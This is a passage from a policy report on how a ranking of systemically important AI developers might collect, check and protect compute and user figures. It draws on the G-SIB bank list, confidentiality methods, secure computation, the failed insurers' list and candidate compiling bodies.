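Seasonal changes would also complicate user counts. The illustrative field for weekly users covers the last full week of December, when many schools and offices are closed. That would be a bad week to score, because a drop in users would be weak evidence of a developer's intentions.

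A bank has a reason to look small under the G-SIB rules, but an AI developer might want to look small to a supervisor and large to investors or customers at the same time. The compiler can easily check for this by comparing a company's return with its public and investor statements. If a company told investors that it had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity but entered 1.3 on its return, the compiler should ask it to reconcile the two figures.

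The bank research also suggests starting collection early. Naylor and colleagues could separate the surcharge's effect from seasonal changes because they had data from before the surcharge took effect. An authority that gathered monthly AI figures for a few years before attaching any consequences to them would have a similar baseline. If it began collecting only when the duties took effect, it might never be able to separate their effect from seasonal changes.

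### Checks on a developer's return

Averaging limits what a developer gains from a well-timed dip, but the developer could still report a false average. To detect that, a compiler would need some combination of the checks below. The assessments of what each check would find are inferences, while the last column describes existing rules and practice.

| Check | What it would find | What it would miss | In use for AI developers now |
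|---|---|---|---|
| Internal sign-off | Slips, missing sites, unexplained jumps | A misreading that the whole company shares, or a lie by the person who signs | For listed companies' financial reports |
| Outside audit | Figures without records behind them, departures from the definitions | Window dressing, activity missing from the records | For listed companies' annual accounts; in Illinois from 2028 |
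| Cloud, chip and energy records | Large gaps in capacity | Small gaps, and what the chips were doing | Only in outside researchers' estimates |
| Inspection | Hidden records, contradictions between staff and documents | Facilities beyond the authority's reach | In the EU, for compliance with the AI Act |
| Penalties | Nothing directly, but they discourage lying | Honest errors | In the EU and some US states, for breaches of existing AI laws |

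**Internal sign-off.** A named executive would confirm that the company had followed the instructions and checked the figures. This takes little effort and makes it harder for everyone to assume that someone else checked them. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 already requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a US-listed company to certify its quarterly and annual reports. This requirement now applies to Anthropic, but it covers financial reports, and there appears to be no equivalent for total compute or users. The executive would also catch mistakes that the template's automated checks miss, such as a plausible figure for the wrong year.

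An outside auditor could trace a sample of training runs back to the cluster's logs and recalculate the FLOP for each. For user counts, the auditor could rerun the company's query on the original activity records and see whether test accounts or duplicates were counted. Both checks need a precise standard. The European Commission allows a 30% margin for training compute, so an auditor applying it would have to pass a figure that was 25% too low.

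Illinois will require annual audits from 2028 under a law much like California's, which covers safety frameworks and incidents, so the auditors will probably not see yearly totals for compute or users. They could still help with a later ranking, because they would already know the companies' systems and would need less preparation to check reported figures. The developers would presumably pay them, as companies pay their financial auditors, which gives the auditors some reason to avoid disputes with the developers.

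**Cloud and chip records.** When one company rents chips to another, both know how many, so their reports should match. If the supplier reports 300,000 and the customer 200,000, at least one figure is wrong. The comparison would work well for Anthropic and OpenAI, which rent nearly all their capacity, but poorly for Google, which owns its chips and divides them internally. It would not expose the ten-day gap in the earlier example, because the supplier would truthfully report the same gap. Two companies could also agree on a false number, but they would have to keep their invoices and contracts consistent with it.

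Chip capacity also limits how much compute a developer can plausibly report. A developer whose chips could perform 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP in a year at full speed would certainly be wrong if it reported 2 × 10^27. A report of 2 × 10^26 would imply that its chips averaged 13% of their peak speed, which is low but possible for a company that does a lot of reinforcement learning. A supervisor should ask for an explanation before treating that report as false.

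**Energy records.** Electricity meter readings are hard to dispute, but estimating chip counts from them takes some guesswork. Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025 imply about 1,090 watts per H100 equivalent for OpenAI and about 1,180 for Anthropic, partly because the companies use different chips. Applying OpenAI's ratio to Anthropic's electricity use would overstate Anthropic's capacity by about 8%. Power records could therefore reveal 300,000 missing chips out of a million, but probably not 50,000.

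Electricity data are useful because they are continuous. Hourly readings would show a ten-day drop at the end of December if the chips were switched off, but not if another customer used them instead. The readings also can't distinguish training from inference or one developer's work from another's. Electricity data are best used alongside rental records, which identify the customer.

Internal deployment would be the hardest figure to check by any of these routes. No supplier or customer keeps a matching record of how many agents a developer runs on its own research, and whether a run counts as an experiment or as routine internal work depends partly on how the developer labels it. Whoever compiles the figures would have to rely on the developer's logs and on people able to examine them.

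An inspector can follow up on an odd answer and ask for records that the form doesn't cover. But the EU's existing inspection powers are for enforcing the AI Act, which doesn't require this kind of report, and many of the data centres are in the United States. An authority that wanted to count chips in another country would need that country's help, or would have to rely on copies of the records.

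A fine deters a company from filing a false return only if the company thinks it might be caught. Under the AI Act's ceiling of 3% of worldwide turnover, a company with turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Suppose the same ceiling applied to a ranking, and a false return would save that company €200 million by keeping it out of a stricter group. With a 20% chance of detection, the expected fine is at most €120 million, which is less than the company would save. If better records raise the chance to 50%, the expected fine could reach €300 million, which is more than the company would save.

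Penalties for honest errors should be much lighter than those for deliberate misreporting, especially when the company finds and corrects the error itself. Otherwise an employee who discovers in June that the March return was wrong has a good reason to keep quiet. Fining a company for window dressing would be hard, since the authority would have to prove why the company gave up its chips in late December. It would be more practical to sort companies into narrower groups, with obligations rising in many small steps instead of a few large ones. A company just above a boundary would then gain little by slipping below it.

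## Which figures could stay confidential

Compulsory reporting does not have to mean full publication, because a supervisor can check figures that the public never sees. The bank exercise publishes only some of its figures.

### Three layers of access

| Layer | What it contains for banks | Who sees it | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential return | The completed workbook, with breakdowns, comments and trial measures | The national supervisor, the Basel Committee's Secretariat and a small working group | Finding errors and testing changes to the method |
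| Public disclosure | Thirteen indicator values for each bank | Everyone | Letting outsiders recalculate a score |
| Published result | Scores, buckets and the list | Everyone | Showing which banks matter most and which must hold extra capital |

The Basel Committee leaves the banks' names on the returns it gives to the working group. Without the names, reviewers could not compare a bank's figures with last year's return or with its accounts.

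The confidential layer lets supervisors use data that they could not publish. *Cryptography and the Economics of Supervisory Information* (Flood, Katz and colleagues, 2013) describes two indexes of financial stress from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, one based only on public data and one that added confidential supervisory data. The second would have been significantly more accurate at the height of the financial crisis. Naylor and colleagues likewise needed confidential quarterly data to find the year-end dips in banks' derivatives.

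Published figures let outsiders check the supervisors' work. The Basel Committee has published indicator values for each bank in its main sample going back to 2013, so a rival bank or a graduate student can recalculate a score and question any difference from the official one.

An AI exercise could use the same three layers but would probably publish fewer raw figures. A large bank's published accounts show its size, whereas many frontier AI companies stopped disclosing their pretraining compute in 2024, according to *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026).

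### Why publish anything

A former employee, a cloud supplier or a researcher may notice that a published figure cannot be right. Officials would lose that help if they kept every return secret. Publication also restrains officials. If they moved a developer into a group with lighter requirements after heavy lobbying, outsiders would need the figures to tell whether the move was justified.

Developers have their own reason to want some openness, because each developer's score depends on what the others report. In the earlier example, developer D would have joined the list simply because B reported only half of its compute. D could hardly contest that result if it could see neither B's figure nor the sample total.

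Disclosure could also help warn the wider market. Abbe, Khandani and Lo (2011), in *Privacy-Preserving Methods for Sharing Financial Risk Exposures*, argue that industry-wide data could have given early warning of the insurer AIG's unusually concentrated position in credit default swaps, contracts that pay out when a borrower defaults. A hospital group choosing an AI supplier might similarly want to know how many other hospitals would lose service at the same time if that supplier failed.

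### Why keep some figures secret

**Trade secrets.** Chan and colleagues rate data on how a company divides its compute as highly sensitive, because they reveal both its resources and how productively its researchers use them. Charnock and colleagues add that competitors could use such data to detect a new pretraining run well before release. Disclosing a sudden shift of compute towards internal use could also push rivals to speed up their own automated research, which would work against the reporting system's aim of reducing risk.

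These concerns are much stronger for breakdowns than for company totals. Competitors already estimate one another's capacity, as OpenAI did for Anthropic in its memo to investors, and Epoch AI publishes estimates. A rounded total from last year would add little to what rivals know.

**Security.** Knowing that a developer has a million chips would do little to help a thief steal its model's weights. The data centre's address, network layout and monitoring gaps would help far more. The illustrative fields include none of these details, but a breakdown of capacity by supplier or a list of hospitals and power companies that depend on one model could help an attacker choose a target.

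**Competition law.** Rivals that can see one another's current capacity and sales can more easily keep prices high. Competition authorities may treat exchanging such information as a violation even if the companies never agree on a price. US guidance for health care from the 1990s, withdrawn in 2023, gave a rough test for statistics compiled from competitors' data. A third party had to manage the collection, the data had to be more than three months old, and at least five firms had to contribute, with none supplying more than 25% of any statistic. By Epoch AI's estimates, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had more than 25% of the five leading laboratories' capacity at the end of 2025, so even an industry total would have failed that test.

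A government that collects figures under a reporting law is in a different position from companies that exchange them privately. Even so, the government would be wise to publish recent capacity and sales only in broad terms.

Some figures would be market-sensitive, because Anthropic and SpaceX now have listed shares. An official who read in a return that Anthropic had lost a fifth of its users could profit by selling its shares before the news came out. The compiling body would have to restrict its staff's trading and release its results to everyone at a fixed time, as statistical agencies do with unemployment figures. This risk is a reason to control access before publication, but little reason to keep the figures secret permanently.

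### What AI laws protect now

Under *Article 78* of the EU AI Act, the European Commission and other authorities must protect intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets, including source code. *Recital 167* also lists public and national security as protected interests.

The code of practice limits access further. A cross beside each item on the *Model Documentation Form* shows which readers it is meant for, and authorities must state a legal basis and purpose when they request an item. Some readers also get less precise figures than others, for example on training compute.

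Developers that sign the code keep the form for at least ten years, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, but Article 78 requires authorities to delete data once they no longer need it for its original purpose. The compiler of a yearly ranking needs old returns to correct mistakes and compare scores over time, so the ranking's rules would have to allow the compiler to keep them.

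A post on the Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that Article 78 of the EU AI Act favours secrecy in practice. According to the post, regulators must meet a "strictly necessary" test that the Act does not define, while a company can often obstruct access just by claiming confidentiality. If that is right, a compiler that decided case by case what to publish would face a dispute every year. A reporting law could avoid most of these disputes by specifying in advance which fields are public.

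California's SB 53 lets developers redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. A developer must describe the type of information it removed and its reasons, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The law also exempts incident reports and summaries of internal-use risk from public records requests. Charnock and colleagues note that New York's RAISE Act also requires confidential quarterly summaries of internal use.

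A developer can redact parts of a written safety framework and readers can still use the rest. But ranking developers by share requires every figure, so a reporting template should allow redactions only in the public version.

### How a score can reveal a secret figure

Suppose a compiler keeps each developer's compute secret but publishes the compute scores and the sample total. The four developers in the invented sample use 100 units between them, and A scores 4,000 basis points. Anyone can then calculate A's compute:

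**4,000 ÷ 10,000 × 100 = 40 units**

Banks do not have this problem, because their indicator values are already public.

Withholding the total would not keep each developer's compute confidential. D knows that it used 10 units and scored 1,000, so it can calculate the total as 10 × 10,000 ÷ 1,000, or 100. D can then work out every rival's compute. An outsider could do the same as soon as any developer disclosed its figure, for example in a prospectus.

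Revisions can also reveal confidential figures. If the compiler adds developer E and publishes totals of, say, 100 without it and 112 with it, readers can work out that E used 12 units. Flood and colleagues give the example of a university that publishes average salaries by department every month. When one professor joins a department and nothing else changes, a reader who knows the number of staff can calculate the new professor's salary.

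Published totals can reveal which firms they cover, as has happened with bank data. US regulators give banks confidential ratings, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation published totals for 15 large banks with certain ratings without naming them. Flood identified the banks with a high degree of accuracy by comparing those totals with public accounts.

### Ways to publish less

The next table shows what D could learn about A's 40 units under different publication rules. In each case D knows its own compute, and the compiler does not publish the total.

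| What the compiler publishes | What D could work out about A | What the public loses |
|---|---|---|
| Exact compute scores | 40 units | Nothing |
| Compute scores in ranges 1,000 points wide | Between 23 and 90 units | The order of developers with similar scores |
| Exact compute scores, a year late | 40 units, but a year ago | A current ranking |
| Exact combined scores only | Nothing exact, unless D knows A's other indicators | The reason for each score |
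| Buckets for the combined score only | A wide range at most | Most of the means to check or contest a result |

The range in the second row comes from D's own score. If the compiler reports that D scored between 500 and 1,500, D's 10 units are between 5% and 15% of the total, so D can infer that the total is between 67 and 200 units. A's range of 3,500 to 4,500 then means that A used between 23 and 90 units. If the compiler also published the total of 100, D would know that A used between 35 and 45.

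Delayed disclosure works well for figures that go out of date quickly. If a developer used 40 units of compute last year and has since tripled that, it now uses 120, so last year's figure is a poor guide to its current resources. However, rivals who know its growth rate can estimate the current figure from the old one. Charnock and colleagues also suggest disclosing normalised figures, such as growth since last year, but rivals could convert these back into amounts using a single old disclosure.

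Combined scores hide less than they seem to. Suppose a ranking averages three indicators: direct users, users through partners and use in critical sectors. The user counts are public and give A scores of 2,500 and 2,000. If A's combined score is 3,000, its critical-sector score must be:

**(3 × 3,000) − 2,500 − 2,000 = 4,500**

If the compiler published only that A was in the 2,500 to 3,500 bucket, the critical-sector score could be from 3,000 to 6,000. When the other indicators are public, buckets therefore protect a confidential one much better than exact scores do.

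Each extra published statistic narrows the possible values of the confidential figures. Flood and colleagues explain that someone with about as many independent totals as there are secret numbers can usually solve for all of them. If a compiler published the combined scores under several sets of weights to show that the ranking was robust, it might reveal the indicators it had promised to protect.

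Statistical agencies often add random noise to their results so that nobody can tell whether one person's data are included. That works for a census, but Flood and colleagues point out that the largest firms have too few comparable firms around them to be concealed this way. If A accounts for 40% of the total, the noise would have to be about that large to hide whether A is included. They suggest a weaker guarantee that hides only changes up to a chosen size. With a limit of five units, readers would struggle to tell whether A used 38 or 42 but could still see that it was large.

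A first ranking could publish each developer's bucket immediately and its exact combined score two years later. Each developer should receive its own score and calculation privately. An independent reviewer with access to all the returns could hear complaints, since developers would otherwise have to trust the compiler about each other's figures.

### Adding figures without revealing them

Secure computation lets several parties calculate a joint result without showing one another their inputs. Abbe and colleagues describe a simple version for sums. Every pair of firms privately exchanges random numbers. Each firm then adds the numbers it received to its secret figure, subtracts the numbers it sent, and publishes the result.

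In this example, A, B and C have 40, 30 and 20 units. They do the arithmetic modulo 1,000, which means adding or subtracting 1,000 until the answer lies between 0 and 999. A gives 617 to B and 254 to C. B gives 389 to A and 702 to C. C gives 91 to A and 545 to B.

| Firm | Secret figure | Numbers received | Numbers given | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 389 + 91 | 617 + 254 | −351, which becomes 649 |
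| B | 30 | 617 + 545 | 389 + 702 | 101 |
| C | 20 | 254 + 702 | 91 + 545 | 340 |

The published results add up to 1,090, which becomes 90, the sum of the three secret figures. The random numbers cancel out because one firm adds each number and another subtracts it.

B cannot recover A's figure from the published 649, because B doesn't know which numbers A exchanged with C. But B can subtract its own 30 from the total and learn that A and C have 60 units between them. If B and C share what they know, they can work out A's figure exactly. The method needs at least three firms, because with only two, each could always work out the other's figure from the total.

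Abbe and colleagues demonstrated the protocol on quarterly property lending by Bank of America, JPMorgan and Wells Fargo from 1986 to 2010. They also showed that firms can calculate a measure of market concentration by running the protocol twice, first to find the total and then to sum the squares of their shares.

Danish farmers used secure computation in 2008 to set the price of sugar-beet contracts without revealing individual bids. Flood and colleagues also describe a working Estonian system that combined companies' financial statistics for a ministry. In 2013 they estimated that secure computation between two parties was roughly 10,000 times slower than ordinary computation, so a calculation that normally takes milliseconds would take tens of seconds. That delay hardly matters when adding up a dozen figures once a year.

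The protocol's main limitation is that it hides the inputs without verifying them. If C entered 2 units instead of 20, the total would be 72. C's score would fall from 2,222 to 278, while A's would rise from 4,444 to 5,556, and nobody could tell from the published results which firm had lied. Abbe and colleagues accept that inspections and penalties would still be necessary, but they expect firms to be more truthful when their figures stay private. That may hold for a general risk index, but it is less convincing for a ranking that imposes duties, because C gains from a low score whether or not anyone sees its figure.

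An auditor could check each input inside the company before it entered the calculation. But if every developer already trusts one supervisor with its figures, that supervisor can add them up without secure computation. The technique would be more useful across borders. Flood and colleagues suggest that national supervisors could calculate joint statistics without sending the underlying data abroad. American, European and Asian authorities could each contribute a checked subtotal, for example. Publishing exact shares of the result would still expose the developers' figures, as described above.

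No published system appears to use this technique to add up AI developers' compute or users. Chan and colleagues come closest in purpose, recommending that governments develop confidential reporting, perhaps as industry-wide aggregates. Such aggregates would help track the industry, but they can't be used to rank the companies in it.

Recent technical work covers related problems. *Applications of Secure Multi-Party Computation in Financial Services* (2026) reviews ways for institutions to calculate joint measures of risk without revealing their portfolios. *Private Map-Secure Reduce* (2025) describes a general system for combining private data that releases a result only if enough parties take part.

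The closest practical trial with a frontier developer involved testing a model. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes how the non-profit OpenMined put an Anthropic model and the UK AI Safety Institute's biology questions into a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that runs only approved code. Anthropic did not see the questions, the institute did not see the model's weights, and the test took under two hours. A similar enclave could add up the figures that developers report, but the trial did not attempt this.

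### Where each field could go

The table assigns the report's illustrative fields to layers. The confidential return would contain every exact figure, so labeling a figure "public disclosure" means the public would also see some version of it.

| Field | Layer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Training compute by model | Public disclosure, as an order of magnitude | Legal thresholds already reveal the rough scale, while an exact figure could show how efficient a developer's methods are |
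| 2. Research and training compute | Confidential return | It could reveal a large training run before release |
| 3. Inference for outside users | Confidential return | Rivals could combine it with revenue to estimate profit margins |
| 4. Inference for internal use | Confidential return | A visible increase could push rivals to automate research faster |
| 5. Hosted inference | Confidential return | It shows how much business a developer does through each cloud provider |
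| 6–8. Capacity owned and rented | Public disclosure of net capacity, rounded and a year late | Outside estimates already exist, but lists of suppliers and customers would expose contracts and possible targets |
| 9–10. Direct monthly and weekly users | Public disclosure | EU law already requires similar counts from some services, and outsiders can compare them with surveys |
| 11. Users through partners | Public disclosure of the total | The total shows a model's reach, while the breakdown by partner is commercially sensitive |
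| 12. Paying accounts | Public disclosure | Companies already announce similar figures when it suits them |
| 13. Business customers | Public disclosure, in common spending bands | Anthropic's prospectus already contains a similar count, and the bands name no customers |
| 14. Tokens processed | Confidential return | Anyone who knew a model's size could use it to estimate field 3 |
| 15. Agent-hours | Confidential return | The definition is untested, and the internal part reveals how far research is automated |
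| 16. Active products | Public disclosure of the total | It shows indirect reach without identifying any product |
| 17. Critical-sector use | Confidential return | Details could guide attackers to services that depend on one model |
| 18. Internal deployment | Confidential return, with a short public summary | Exact figures reveal research strategy, but the public has an interest in knowing what the models are allowed to do |

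## Which body could compile and publish a ranking

A body that compiles the ranking from every developer's exact figures needs a way to obtain them, and the developers need a reason to trust it with them. The bank list suggests that it need not be an international body with strong legal powers, since neither of the two bodies behind that list has such powers.

### Why banks hand over their figures

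Neither the Basel Committee nor the FSB could take a bank to court for failing to report a figure. The Basel Committee's *Charter* gives it no formal supranational authority, and its decisions have no legal force. The *Charter of the Financial Stability Board* (2012) likewise creates no legal rights or obligations. The FSB has had legal personality since January 2013, when it became a not-for-profit association under Swiss law (FSB, 2018).

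National supervisors can compel a bank to report where their own law allows it, and officials from the same authorities run the Basel Committee and the FSB. The US Federal Reserve sits on both and requires large US banks to file the form that supplies the G-SIB figures. China's finance ministry and central bank belong to the FSB, as do the US Treasury and the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

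Members of the Committee promise to put its standards into their national rules on an agreed timetable and to let the Committee review the result. They send representatives senior enough to commit their institutions. A government that ignored a standard would not break a treaty, but its officials would have to explain themselves to officials in other member countries, whose help they need with their own banks abroad.

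Both bodies decide by consensus. This gives each member something close to a veto, so the FSB does not publish a list over a member's open objection. Most of the Committee's Secretariat staff are on temporary loan from member authorities, so many have probably handled confidential bank data.

According to the FSB, member authorities impose four kinds of requirement on banks listed as G-SIBs. Besides the capital surcharge, a G-SIB must have enough "total loss-absorbing capacity", meaning capital and debt that authorities can use to cover losses so that taxpayers don't have to. It must also plan for its own orderly failure and meet stricter expectations about risk management and data.

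Industrial and Commercial Bank of China moved from bucket 2 to bucket 3 in 2025, which raised its surcharge from 1.5% to 2%, according to 第一财经's *2026全球系统重要性银行名单公布* (2026), a Chinese business news report. The increase applies from January 2027, and the Chinese authorities are responsible for enforcing it.

An AI ranking would need to reproduce the parts of this arrangement that make it work, which suggests six tests for a compiling body:

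- National law must let someone demand the figures from each developer and pass them on.
- Members must include the main developers' home countries, above all the United States and China.
- Staff must be able to recognise an implausible compute or user figure.
- The body must keep returns secret, including from governments that would like to see a rival country's figures.
- The ranked companies must not control its budget, staff or definitions.
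- Being on the list must change what a company has to do.

The consequences required by the last test give developers a reason to distort their figures, but without consequences, governments would have little reason to keep paying for the ranking. The first two tests are the hardest to meet. A new body could hire good technical staff within a year or two, but it could not make a country join.

### How the insurers' list ended

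International supervisors once had a similar list for insurance companies but later dropped it. In July 2013 the FSB (2013) named nine global systemically important insurers, using a method from the International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS). The IAIS had requested nonpublic data from about 50 companies, 14 of them American, according to ThinkAdvisor's *FSB to Name Global Systemically Important Insurers in July* (2013). The FSB told ThinkAdvisor that insurers could not contest the decision.

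The FSB updated the list in 2014, 2015 and 2016. US representatives refused to endorse a new list in 2017, according to two unnamed sources cited by the trade publication Risk.net (*US blocking new list of global too-big-to-fail insurers*). The representatives wanted to suspend the list until the IAIS had developed a method for assessing risky activities instead of individual companies. A source cited in *Global regulators to ditch 'too big to fail' gauge for insurers* (Schroeder and Price, 2017) also described pressure from the US Treasury. Insurers had lobbied for this change in method for years.

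By then, two of the nine companies on the global list had lost their US designation through a binding legal process. MetLife had successfully challenged its designation in 2016, and US regulators removed AIG's in September 2017. Both were still on the global list, which was compiled through a largely closed process. Julie Mix McPeak, then Tennessee's insurance commissioner, told Risk.net that it was hard to reconcile the two results.

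The FSB (2017) announced that it would publish no new list that year and that the existing requirements would continue for the companies named in 2016. It published no new list in 2018 either. In November 2019 the IAIS adopted the Holistic Framework to replace the list, which the FSB then suspended for three years. The FSB (2022) dropped the list altogether, and the FSB (2025) reaffirmed that decision after a review. The planned capital surcharge for insurers would have applied from 2022 to companies named in 2020, but the FSB named none that year.

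The supervisors also had substantive objections to the list. The IAIS's *Holistic Framework for Systemic Risk in the Insurance Sector* (2018) criticised it as "binary", because a few insurers faced extra measures while the rest of the sector did not. It argued that insurers can spread a shock without any of them failing, for example when many sell similar assets at once. When the list ended, the IAIS (2022) described the new framework as more forward-looking and more useful in a crisis, and noted that its measures covered far more insurers. The IAIS (2025) repeated that the framework was more effective than naming individual companies.

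Carrier Management (2017) reported that Nicolas Jeanmart of the trade body Insurance Europe called the list flawed because size largely determined which insurers were on it and being listed automatically led to capital increases. The industry regarded AIG, which needed a $182 billion rescue in 2008, as an exception because its activities were unusually risky.

The IAIS still gathers figures from individual insurers and reports any concentration of risk to the FSB, which can publicly identify an insurer it considers systemically important. The FSB also publishes a separate list of insurers that must plan for an orderly failure, based on what national authorities report about their own companies.

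Both the political and the technical problems could recur with AI. All five laboratories in Epoch AI's compute estimates belong to US companies, so there would be little to rank if the US refused to take part. If a US court decided that a developer was not systemically important, an international body would struggle to keep applying the label.

Risks that developers share would be just as easy to miss. Suppose three developers each have 8% of all users and run their models in the same cloud provider's data centres. None looks especially important on its own, but one failure at the provider could cut off 24% of users. A ranking of developers would not reveal this shared dependence, which the illustrative field for hosted inference would help a supervisor notice.

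A score based on shares also puts some company first even in an industry whose failure would do little harm to anyone else. This is partly why the IAIS wanted to compare insurers with banks. A body ranking AI developers would likewise need evidence from outside the ranking, such as how long hospitals or banks could operate without a particular model.

The insurers' list ended while the bank list continued. A likely explanation is that supervisors had seen one bank's failure spread to others but doubted that ordinary insurance worked the same way. AI resembles banking if customers cannot quickly replace a developer that fails, and insurance if the main danger is a weakness that many developers share. Supervisors should find out which comparison fits better before they commit to a permanent public list.

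### Existing bodies

The table applies the six tests to six candidates. The entries are assessments, and "secrecy" refers to confidential company returns.

| Candidate | Legal access to figures | US and China | Technical skill | Secrecy | Independence from developers | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FSB | Through its members, mainly for financial firms | Both | Strong in finance, limited in AI | Strong | Strong | Only in finance |
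| OECD | None without new national laws | US only | Strong in statistics | Strong | Strong | None |
| Network of national AI institutes | Mostly voluntary | US only | Strong in testing models | Varies by institute | Fairly strong | None |
| UN scientific panel on AI | None | Experts from both, but not as government delegates | Strong in research | Not designed for it | Depends on members' other interests | None |
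| EU AI Office | Strong for models on the EU market | Neither | Growing | Legal duty | Strong | Fines for breaking the AI Act |
| Private research groups | None | Can study both | Strong on compute | By contract | Depends on funding | Reputation |

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) has the right countries as members, but its charter covers financial authorities and weaknesses in the financial system rather than AI developers. Members can give it other tasks only within that framework, and most members could not lawfully require an AI developer to disclose its total inference compute.

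A body responsible for financial stability could examine how many banks depend on the same AI developer. A list of developers that are critical to finance would fit its mandate and could draw on supervisors' existing powers over banks and their suppliers. The list would omit developers that hospitals or power companies depend on but banks do not.

**The OECD** is better suited to writing the template, because much of its work is making figures from different countries comparable, and it already runs the voluntary reporting framework for AI developers. But it cannot require companies to provide figures, and China is not a member, so Chinese developers would probably be missing from the sample totals.

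Nine countries and the European Union launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024, and it has since adopted a name that emphasises measurement and evaluation. Its members know how to test models, but according to *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026), each company decides, release by release, whether to give them access.

The US member has also been unstable. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation resigned in July 2026 after about three months. The administration had already replaced its original choice because he had once worked for Anthropic. An annual ranking needs an office that asks for the same figures every year, whoever is in charge.

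**The UN panel** is even less suitable. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 to summarise scientific evidence, and its 40 experts serve in a personal capacity. The United States voted against their appointment in February 2026. The panel could advise on how to measure dependence on AI, but it has no authority to collect trade secrets or impose duties.

The EU AI Office has the strongest legal powers of the six, though it would need a new legal basis to compile company totals. Using a ranking to place heavier duties on mostly American companies would also risk a trade dispute. The office could more easily defend a list based on use within the EU, since European governments have an interest in knowing which services their own hospitals and businesses rely on.

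Private groups can publish early and change their methods quickly, as Epoch AI does, but developers can ignore their questions. Some groups also avoid ranking. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) assesses how well 24 countries are prepared to govern frontier AI, and warns readers not to treat the results as a ranking. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh led the work for the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in China, with contributors from companies including Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei, MiniMax and Tencent.

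The report is still encouraging in that it shows Chinese companies will take part in international work on AI governance. It also calls for comparable evidence that others can review. But it defines frontier AI by capability and sets no compute threshold, so even the test for which developers a shared template covers would need negotiation.

None of the six bodies passes every test. The most important gap is in the United States, where no national authority collects total compute, deployment and user figures from developers. An international secretariat could not fill this gap, because there would be no US authority to send it the largest returns.

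### A US standards body funded by developers

A US-led standards body for frontier AI could fill part of that gap. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, called for one on 14 July 2026 in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He proposed modelling it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that supervises US brokerage firms. Those firms fund FINRA, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees it.

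Under the plan, as Kahn describes it, the leading AI companies would fund the new body, but its board would include independent experts and people from the open-source community. The body would decide which models count as frontier and test them for dangerous capabilities. At first, developers would voluntarily submit their models 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, passing them could become a condition of offering a model in the United States.

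The body could coordinate a slowdown in development if the tests revealed major risks, according to Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026). Hassabis hoped to have it operating before the end of the year (Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026)).

Three days after the essay appeared, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. The SEC would oversee the body. Kahn explains that the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations of this kind. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed the idea, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk called it thoughtful. David Sacks, formerly the administration's lead adviser on AI, preferred it to direct government regulation.

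Neither plan, as reported in July, would have the body add up developers' compute or users. But if developers needed the body's approval to operate in the United States, it could require a yearly report from each one, including foreign companies with American customers. The SEC already belongs to the FSB, so it has experience contributing national figures to an international process.

The main objection is that the companies would be paying the body that supervises them. Critics of FINRA, including Senator Elizabeth Warren, argue that it favours the firms that fund it. In one of Kahn's examples, which is especially relevant to a ranking, FINRA gained the power to label high-risk brokerages as "restricted" but applied the label to no one in the first year. SLCG Economic Consulting identified at least 13 firms that it thought should have received it.

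SLCG works with firms involved in securities litigation, so it is not neutral, and some of its 13 cases may have been debatable. Even so, a body that depends on a few large companies for its budget might hesitate to put one of them in a group with heavier duties. If five developers split the costs equally and one stopped paying, the body would lose 20% of its budget.

Nguyen and colleagues propose to reduce this problem by separating three jobs. Only funders outside the industry would pay for writing the standards, while AI companies would pay for shared testing tools. Institutions with a record of working in the public interest would carry out the evaluations. Companies would also sign agreements tying several years of funding to guaranteed access, so that they could not quietly withdraw either.

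The same division of work would suit a ranking. A publicly funded office could write the definitions, companies could pay for the reporting software, and independent auditors could check the figures companies report. Independence from the companies matters most for the definitions, since a company could gain more from a favourable rule on hosted models than from a small error in its figures.

Nguyen and colleagues raise two further problems that would affect a ranking. A body with early access to every leading developer's models would be a major target for spies, and so would one that held all their compute figures. Allied governments would also be reluctant to let an American body, funded by American companies, set standards for them. Nguyen and colleagues recommend reserving seats for those governments from the start.

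Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who directs the safety non-profit LawZero, wants a clear path from voluntary to mandatory rules, as well as independent audits of whether companies comply. A share-based ranking would also need mandatory reporting for anything beyond a trial.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes instead that government authorise several private bodies to certify developers. Developers that chose to take part would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models. Competition between the bodies might produce better safety methods.

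Certifiers would be poorly placed to compile a ranking unless the government required them all to use the same reporting form, because developers could otherwise choose whichever certifier's definitions made them look smaller. Ball does identify one useful role for certifiers, as go-betweens when competition law makes it risky for developers to exchange information directly.

### A global agency

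OpenAI has supported a body with wider membership. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog*, citing Bloomberg, describes a formal organisation of governments that the United States would lead and China would join. The organisation would develop safety benchmarks, share information about risks and coordinate policy.

Such a body would pass the membership test, which no US regulator could do alone. But the reported plan does not include company filings or a ranking, and it leaves open why China would accept American leadership. The FSB and the Basel Committee avoid that difficulty because they decide everything by consensus.

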